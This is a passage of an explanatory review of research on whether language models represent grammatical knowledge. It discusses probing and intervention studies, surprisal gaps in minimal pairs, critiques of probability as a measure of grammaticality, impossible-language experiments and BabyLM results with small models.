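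This finding is compatible with the results of the grammaticality probes, which test for something else. A model might represent the tree correctly and still choose the wrong verb form because "guards are" is such a common sequence. It might also choose the right form by a shortcut that doesn't involve the tree. But the study does undermine the inference from "a probe can recover this property" to "the model relies on it", which is just as uncertain for grammaticality.

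A probe can find a direction in a model's activations that the rest of the network doesn't use. Suppose the activations at some layer consist of two numbers, one recording whether the subject is singular and the other whether the sentence so far contains an error. If the later layers use only the first number to compute the next token, a probe could read the error perfectly from the second, but setting the second to zero would leave every token's probability and every surprisal gap unchanged. The same can happen in real activations, which have thousands of numbers.

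To settle this, researchers have to intervene on the activations, as in the experiment on grammatical number that Futrell describes, but few have done so. In a review by Graichen and colleagues, 85% of the 147 studies with probes recovered syntactic information, but only 19% of all the studies used interventions. Probes also succeeded about equally often on every kind of construction, while the models' accuracy differed a great deal between constructions. If probes measured how well a model can use a rule, they should succeed more often on the constructions where models are more accurate.

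Existing interventions give mixed results. In a study that Graichen and colleagues describe, Javier Ferrando and Marta Costa-jussà found components of Google's Gemma 2B that handle subject–verb agreement in English and Spanish. Shifting the activations for Spanish sentences towards those for English ones reversed the grammatical number of the verb that the model predicted. In work that Agarwal and colleagues cite, removing the information that a probe had found changed models' behaviour predictably, but not consistently across models and probes.

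Neither Wang and colleagues nor Li and Kim intervened on the models. When Li and Kim subtracted one direction from another, they changed only the probe. Their probes therefore show that many models compute a signal that varies with grammaticality and is largely separate from probability, but not that the signal affects which sentence a model prefers.

The signal could serve some other purpose. Li and Kim mention a hypothesis that models separate true statements from false ones because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, so knowing which kind of text this is helps to predict the next words. Grammatical errors may cluster in the same way. Registering an error would then help a model predict later words, even if the signal played no part in how surprising the error was. Li and Kim point out that researchers could check for this clustering in the Pythia and OLMo training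 texts, which are public.

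## The argument over grammatical knowledge

Some critics of language models argue that probability is the wrong kind of quantity for measuring grammatical knowledge, so no surprisal gap could be evidence of it. Others accept that models may be sensitive to grammar but deny that linguists can learn anything about people from this.

### Correct and probable

Critics still rely on Chomsky's 1957 point that grammaticality and probability are different things. Katzir (2026), in *Linguistics, LLMs, and the inference to the best explanation*, illustrates it with two sentences. "The lettuce the cabbage saw absconded" is grammatical, but people are very unlikely to say it because cabbages don't see and lettuces don't run away. "The key to the cabinets were missing" is ungrammatical, but people often make this kind of mistake.

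The argument has three steps:

1. Speakers distinguish correct sentences from probable ones.
2. A language model outputs only probabilities.
3. Therefore a language model does not make this distinction, and it is a poor theory of what speakers know.

Even if the first two steps are true, the third does not follow, because a system can contain a rule without stating it in its output. Consider a tiny grammar that writes sentences about animals. It chooses "The dog" as the subject with probability 0.999 and "The yak" with probability 0.001, then adds the verb "bark" with the correct ending 99% of the time. "The dog bark" has a probability of about 0.01, and "The yak barks" about 0.001. The ungrammatical string is about ten times as probable as the grammatical one, even though the grammar explicitly contains the agreement rule.

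In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, a reply to commentaries on their earlier article, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) argue that a model can be both probabilistic and hierarchical. One of the commentaries, *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025), argues that human language works in a fundamentally different way from language models, which are probabilistic. Futrell and Mahowald trace such objections to a mistaken inference. Chomsky showed that simple statistics over word sequences cannot characterize a language, and critics conclude that language models cannot do so either, because they are statistical systems that learn from word sequences. But people learn language from sounds, and nobody concludes that they can represent only sounds.

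Whether a neural network learns hierarchical structure can depend on how researchers train it. English turns "The dog that can swim will bark" into a question by moving the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, which gives "Will the dog that can swim bark?" A learner could wrongly conclude that the rule is to move the first auxiliary, which gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?" According to Futrell and Mahowald, researchers found in 2018 that recurrent networks learned a linear rule like this one. In 2025, Kabir Ahuja and colleagues used the same training data with a different training objective, and their models learned the hierarchical rule. This is evidence that a model can learn a general rule, and it holds whether or not the model represents grammaticality separately from likelihood.

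In 2023, Katzir supported the argument with an answer from ChatGPT. Katzir gave it the sentence beginning "The little duck that met the horses with the blue spots yesterday" and asked whether "are" or "destroys" was the better next word. ChatGPT chose "are", which does not agree with "duck", over "destroys", which is grammatical but strange.

The answer was wrong, but a model that has learned the rule could still have the preference behind it. Suppose one writer in ten means to continue with "is", but one in 50 of those writes "are" by mistake, while one writer in 100,000 continues with "destroys". Then "are" follows this beginning 200 times as often as "destroys", even if every writer knows how agreement works. Comparing "is" with "are" would test agreement. Katzir also asked for a judgment instead of measuring probabilities, and a model's judgments often disagree with its probabilities.

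Chomsky's own pair of strings is weaker evidence than it once seemed. In 2000, the computer scientist Fernando Pereira trained a simple model on newspaper text. It predicts each word from the previous one, but only by way of 16 word classes that it works out for itself:

P(next word | previous word) = Σ P(class | previous word) × P(next word | class)

The sum runs over the 16 classes. The model can give "green ideas" a reasonable probability without having seen the two words together, because "green" often comes before words in the same class as "ideas". Pereira found that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" was about 200,000 times as probable as its reversal, a gap of more than 17 bits. Chomsky's claim that both strings are equally remote from English holds for a model that treats all unseen sequences alike, but not for one that groups words into classes. However, a larger gap does not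 mean that a model has learned more grammar. Pereira's model looks back only one word, so it could not learn agreement across "near the guards", yet it separates these two strings by far more than GPT-2 separates the similar pair about flavorless thoughts.

Some linguistic theories hold that an ideal grammar would assign zero probability to every ungrammatical string, which no language model does. Hu and colleagues reply that a model of real text shouldn't do this, because people make mistakes and a useful model has to handle them. They also point out that some critics, including Fox and Katzir (2024), accept that probability can sometimes align with grammaticality closely enough to be informative, so the disagreement is narrower than it sounds. The objection is strongest against the claim that a model represents grammaticality as something distinct from likelihood, which a surprisal gap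 cannot establish.

### The demand for a threshold

Leivada, Günther and Dentella doubt that probability indicates grammatical knowledge, because no cutoff they found classified more than 61% of sentences correctly.

Their demand for a cutoff is too strong, because a measurement can respond reliably to one cause and still depend on many others. Drinking a litre of water makes a person a kilogram heavier, but no cutoff on a bathroom scale separates people who have just drunk a litre from people who haven't. Weighing the same person before and after does detect the water, and comparing the two sentences of a minimal pair works in the same way.

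Lau and colleagues pointed out that any probability cutoff above zero excludes all but a finite number of a language's grammatical sentences. The tiny grammar of dogs and yaks also fails the test, although it contains the agreement rule.

Leivada and colleagues also object that people, unlike models, can judge a sentence without comparing it to a second one. Hu and colleagues respond that a fair test has to suit whatever it tests, citing Andrew Lampinen's example that nobody should judge a squirrel's intelligence by whether it can solve a Rubik's cube. A model is trained to predict text, so the probability it gives a sentence depends on both the sentence's content and its form.

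This explains why string probability is a poor test of whether a single sentence is grammatical, but it doesn't show that grammaticality can be read from a model in some other way. A speaker who hears "The yak barks" recognizes that it is odd but grammatical. If a model represents grammaticality as a separate property, it should contain some quantity that distinguishes grammaticality from oddness in a single sentence. The probes that Wang and colleagues trained come closer to this than probability does, though they still make many mistakes. So the demand for a threshold doesn't undermine the claim that models are sensitive to grammaticality, but it is a reasonable standard for the stronger claim that they represent it.

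Language models write grammatical sentences far more reliably than their probabilities distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu and colleagues relate this contrast to two results in learning theory. In 1967, E. Mark Gold studied a learner that sees examples from an unknown language and must identify it from a list of candidates. He showed that this is impossible except in very restricted cases. In 2024, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan showed that, for any countable list of candidates, a learner can still produce new, correct strings of the unknown language. These theorems show that producing correct strings can be easier than determining which strings are correct, but they concern idealized learners and so do not explain what GPT-2 does.

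### Gaps without grammatical errors

A surprisal gap could also have causes other than grammar. Leivada, Montero and colleagues compare the gap to a diner's facial expression. A diner may look disgusted because a dish has too much salt or too much oregano, so the look alone does not show that the dish is salty. Experiments that vary only the salt will always find that the expression matches the salt.

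*Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* tests the idea by changing the ending of each of 50 ordinary sentences in four ways. One of the sentences begins "John was craving a glass of". The paper has since been revised.

| Condition | Ending | Predicted gap from the ordinary sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | cold water | |
| Less frequent | cold beer | Smallest |
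| Pragmatically odd (possible, but nobody does it) | cold tears | Second smallest |
| Semantically odd (makes no sense) | cold laptops | Second largest |
| Ungrammatical | water cold | Largest |

They reasoned that if probability were a proxy for grammaticality, the ungrammatical ending should stand out from the rest. They measured the surprisal of the sentences in eight models with one to 32 billion parameters. In every model, all three kinds of bad ending produced gaps more than 7.8 bits larger than the gap for the less frequent ending, but the ungrammatical ending did not stand out among them. The table gives the surprisal gap for each of the two odd endings minus the gap for the ungrammatical one, adjusted for the length and frequency of the final nouns.

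| Model | Pragmatically odd minus ungrammatical | Semantically odd minus ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | −0.19 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.54 | 3.72 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.59 | 3.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.94 | 3.78 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.02 | 2.33 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 1.27 | 3.82 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct | 0.96 | 3.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 2.25 | 4.75 |

Nonsense was significantly more surprising than bad grammar in all eight models, but pragmatic oddity was significantly more surprising only in the DeepSeek model. In the other seven, the difference was not significant, though the two gaps may still differ. For the OLMo model, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.85 to 2.78.

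The experiment shows that a researcher can't conclude from a large surprisal gap between two arbitrary sentences that one of them is ungrammatical. But in the usual minimal-pair test, the researcher already knows that the two sentences differ only in grammar, and asks whether that difference affects the model's probabilities. If it does, the model is evidently sensitive to the grammatical difference, even if a difference unrelated to grammar could produce the same gap.

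The odd sentences differ from the ordinary ones in meaning. People seldom write about craving laptops, so the theory of messages and errors also predicts a large gap for these pairs, but it does not predict whether that gap will be larger than the gap for a grammatical error. If a grammatical error adds 10 bits of surprisal, and people write about craving cold water 16,000 times as often as about craving cold laptops, the gap for the nonsensical sentence is about 14 bits, which is 4 bits larger. The order that Leivada, Montero and colleagues tested follows from assuming that surprisal measures only grammaticality, which Hu and colleagues explicitly reject.

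Only the reversed endings isolate grammar, since "cold water" and "water cold" contain the same words and express the same content. All eight models showed a large gap in the right direction on these pairs, so the experiment supports the weakest claim, that models are sensitive to this contrast. Leivada, Montero and colleagues accept that the models distinguish well-formed from ill-formed sentences to a good degree, but attribute this to how poorly the ill-formed ones match the training text. Their data fit both that explanation and the possibility that the models learned a general rule. Tests that use nonsense sentences or filtered training text are better suited to that question.

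Reversing an adjective and a noun is also only one kind of error, and an unusual one. As Leivada, Montero and colleagues acknowledge, that order is normal in Spanish and other Romance languages, which multilingual models have seen. It can also begin a correct English phrase. In another of their ungrammatical sentences, Dan "was gifted a car luxurious", which could continue "enough for a king", so a left-to-right model cannot identify the error with certainty until the full stop. The choice of models may matter too. Four of the eight had further training after the base stage, including the only one for which pragmatic oddity was significantly more surprising than bad grammar.

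A more direct test of the argument would use four sentences that vary word order and meaning independently, with the phrases "cold water", "water cold", "cold laptops" and "laptops cold". If a model's probabilities respond to word order separately from meaning, reversing the words should raise surprisal by a similar amount in both phrases. If surprisal reflects only a general mismatch with familiar text, the reversal might add little to the surprisal of a phrase that is already nonsense.

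### Languages that nobody could speak

The other arguments concern how models learn. Linguists believe that some easily stated rules never occur in a human language, such as a rule that always puts the word for "not" in third position after the verb. No known language places words by counting, and many linguists think people could not acquire such a language in the normal way. In 2023, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote in the *New York Times* that ChatGPT and similar programs are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". If a model learns impossible languages as easily as real ones, its success with English does little to explain why human languages have the rules they do.

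Julie Kallini and colleagues (2024) tested this by training small GPT-2 models on ordinary English and on versions that they had altered systematically. They compared the models by perplexity, which measures the average surprisal per token. Some of the altered versions change the word order of the whole sentence. Others change only one rule, as in this pair, where a separate "s" marks a singular verb:

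- "He clean s his very messy bookshelf"
- "He clean his very messy bookshelf s"

In the first version, the marker comes directly after the verb, as in English. In the second, it comes four words later, whatever those words are. Futrell and Mahowald, who coauthored the study, report that every impossible version was harder for the models to learn than English.

Tim Hunter pointed out in 2025 that the two versions above differ in two ways. The second rule requires counting, but it also puts the marker further from its verb, and distance alone could make a rule harder to learn. The right comparison is with a rule that puts the marker at a distance without counting, for example at the end of the object. With "his very messy bookshelf" both rules give the same result. With a shorter object they differ:

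- "He clean his books every day s" (four words after the verb)
- "He clean his books s every day" (after the object)

People should find the second rule more natural because it depends on a phrase instead of a number. Hunter's analysis does not show whether the same is true of language models, and Leivada, Montero and colleagues note that Hunter recognizes this question is open.

Perplexity can also rise for reasons unrelated to learning. If a program shuffles the words of each sentence at random, even a perfect learner cannot predict the result as well as normal text. A five-word sentence has 120 possible orders, so random shuffling can add up to 6.9 bits to its surprisal. A rule that a reader could reverse exactly, such as writing every sentence backwards, adds no uncertainty, so a perfect learner would find the changed text no more surprising in total than the original. A higher perplexity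 is therefore certain to come from the learner only when the change is reversible.

Leivada, Montero and colleagues object that the altered languages do not form a meaningful scale. Kallini and colleagues treat shuffled text as more impossible than partly reversed text because shuffling separates words that help to predict each other. But this separation is usually thought to matter because people forget earlier words, and language models do not have the same memory limits. Nobody has tested how hard people find the altered versions. Leivada, Montero and colleagues also suggest that the models do worse on shuffled text because it looks less like their training data. That could explain the results for a model trained on ordinary English, but Kallini and colleagues trained new models on the altered text.

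Results from other languages are less favourable to the models. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) tested several languages and found that GPT-2 tended to learn real languages better than impossible ones, but not always. One impossible version of Italian had a lower perplexity than Italian itself. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) reports that the method does not generalize across languages and that models often learn the impossible variants better. The results for each real language were also similar to those for its own impossible variants, so they did not separate the real languages as a group from the impossible ones.

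The failure to separate the two groups is weak evidence by itself, for the same reason as with the threshold. Languages differ in vocabulary, in how a tokenizer splits their words and in the texts available for training, so perplexity varies between them regardless of any preference a model has. These differences are less likely to explain the reversals within a single language, because the two versions share their content. The reversals suggest that the models tend to prefer real languages, but that this depends on the language and the alteration.

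Bowers and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* that a language model fails as a model of human language if it learns impossible languages even partly. They cite their own earlier finding that recurrent networks learned such languages as easily as real ones, and they add that models need many orders of magnitude more text than children do. They also quote researchers who had altered training text themselves and warned that noise in the altered text might account for some or all of the difficulty models had in learning it. A program that rewrites millions of sentences makes mistakes, which leave the new language less regular than the original.

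Futrell and Mahowald reply that a model can be informative about language even if it can learn other things too. They doubt that people meet the standard either, and cite a study by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues (2003) in which participants learned an impossible variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. Leivada, Montero and colleagues cite the same study for a different result, that the brain's language areas became less active as people processed the impossible rules. The two readings are compatible, since people may be able to learn such rules as they would learn a puzzle, without using the system that handles language. In that case, people's accuracy does not show the difference between possible and impossible languages, and a model's perplexity may not either.

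*Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages* (Kallini and Potts, 2025) argues that researchers should stop treating impossible languages as a pass-or-fail test and ask which alterations make a language hard for a model, and why. Futrell and Mahowald endorse this approach. One candidate is greater distance between words that help to predict each other. If distance makes a language hard for models too, it may be part of the reason human languages tend to keep such words close together. The approach depends on good comparisons of the kind Hunter asked for.

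### Simplicity and the training objective

Katzir gives a reason to expect models and people to learn differently. A good theory should fit the data and also be simple. One way to express this is to choose the theory H that makes the following sum as small as possible, where D is the data:

|H| + |D:H|

The first term is the number of bits needed to write down the theory. The second is the number of bits needed to write down the data using the theory, which is the total surprisal of the data under the theory. Training a language model reduces the second term without accounting for the first.

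Suppose that grammar A takes 100 bits to write down and gives a text a total surprisal of 1,000 bits, while grammar B takes 500 bits and gives the text 900 bits. B has the lower surprisal, but A has the lower sum, at 1,100 bits against 1,400. With ten times as much text of the same kind, the sums are 10,100 bits for A and 9,500 for B, so B is better on both criteria. The preference for simplicity therefore matters most when a learner has little data, as a child does.

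Katzir's example is a set of strings such as "aabbbccddd" and "abbcdd". Each has as many a's as c's and as many b's as d's. People can spot this pattern, but ChatGPT could not when Katzir tested it in 2023. Katzir and others have trained small networks with both terms in the objective, and these did better on such patterns.

Futrell and Mahowald agree that how a system learns matters, but they do not think a preference has to appear in the training objective. They argue that in large neural networks, the design of the network and the training process act as soft constraints, which make some solutions more likely without ruling out the rest. For example, Ahuja and colleagues' models learned the hierarchical rule for questions from data that also fit the linear one. Experiments with small models could test whether these soft constraints are strong enough to make up for how little data a child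 gets.

### Small models and children

Researchers who want to know whether children need innate grammatical knowledge can train models on about as much language as a child hears. The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, sets limits of 10 million and 100 million words. If a model without built-in grammar learned English syntax from that much text, the result would weaken the argument that children must be born with some grammatical knowledge.

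Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, review nine papers of this kind and conclude that the models have not done so. The best model scored 81% on BLiMP with 10 million words and 86% with 100 million. Both scores are below the 88.6% for individual crowd workers and well below the score for their majority vote. This model combines masked and left-to-right prediction, and the best purely left-to-right model scored only 75% with 100 million words.

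The models did worse on the constructions that matter most to the debate about children. A GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a benchmark of such constructions. Models of this type were hardly better than chance at forming questions, and training them on more text or a different kind of text did not help. Small models also tend to generalize from the surface properties of a sentence instead of its structure. Ahuja and colleagues reported a more favourable result for questions, but they did not train their models on text aimed at children.

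The overall scores need some caution because they partly reflect vocabulary, and a five-year-old probably wouldn't know all of BLiMP's words either. The small models also did well compared with GPT-2, since their 81% is almost exactly what GPT-2 scored when BLiMP first appeared, after training on far more text. The results for questions are more damaging, because questions are common in speech to children and use ordinary words.

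Bazin and colleagues also question how closely the training resembles childhood. Researchers have not agreed on what a realistic body of text should contain. Speech to children made up only about 10% of the training text for the winning model in the second challenge, and none of the text for the winner of the 10-million-word track in the third. Most models were trained on the same text several times. Ten passes through 100 million words add up to a billion words, about 20 times as many as a child has heard by the age of five, according to the estimate that Bazin and colleagues use. The organizers of the first two challenges defended this repetition by arguing that people remember what they have heard and can learn from it again. Bazin and colleagues reply that this assumption about memory needs justification.

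Bazin and colleagues argue that if small models learned as children do, realistic input should help them. Yet GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words got the same BLiMP score whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia, and other comparisons gave mixed results. The researchers take this as a sign that the models and children learn by different computations.

That inference is less certain than the scores. They acknowledge that children in some communities learn to talk despite hearing very little speech addressed to them. If children can learn from varied kinds of input, a model that does the same is not obviously unlike them. The null result could also come from BLiMP, which covers many constructions that are common in any kind of text and so may not be sensitive enough to detect the effect of the input.

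Bazin and colleagues do not claim that the failures of small models prove the need for innate grammar, since a better network might succeed. Futrell and Mahowald say that the innate biases could be softer and less specific to language than many linguists have assumed, but they do not claim that language models refute innateness. The two papers differ over how much existing models contribute to the question of innateness. A small model that reads 50 million words of realistic input once, and then forms questions as reliably as a five-year-old, would be much stronger evidence against the need for innate grammar than any that Bazin and colleagues found.
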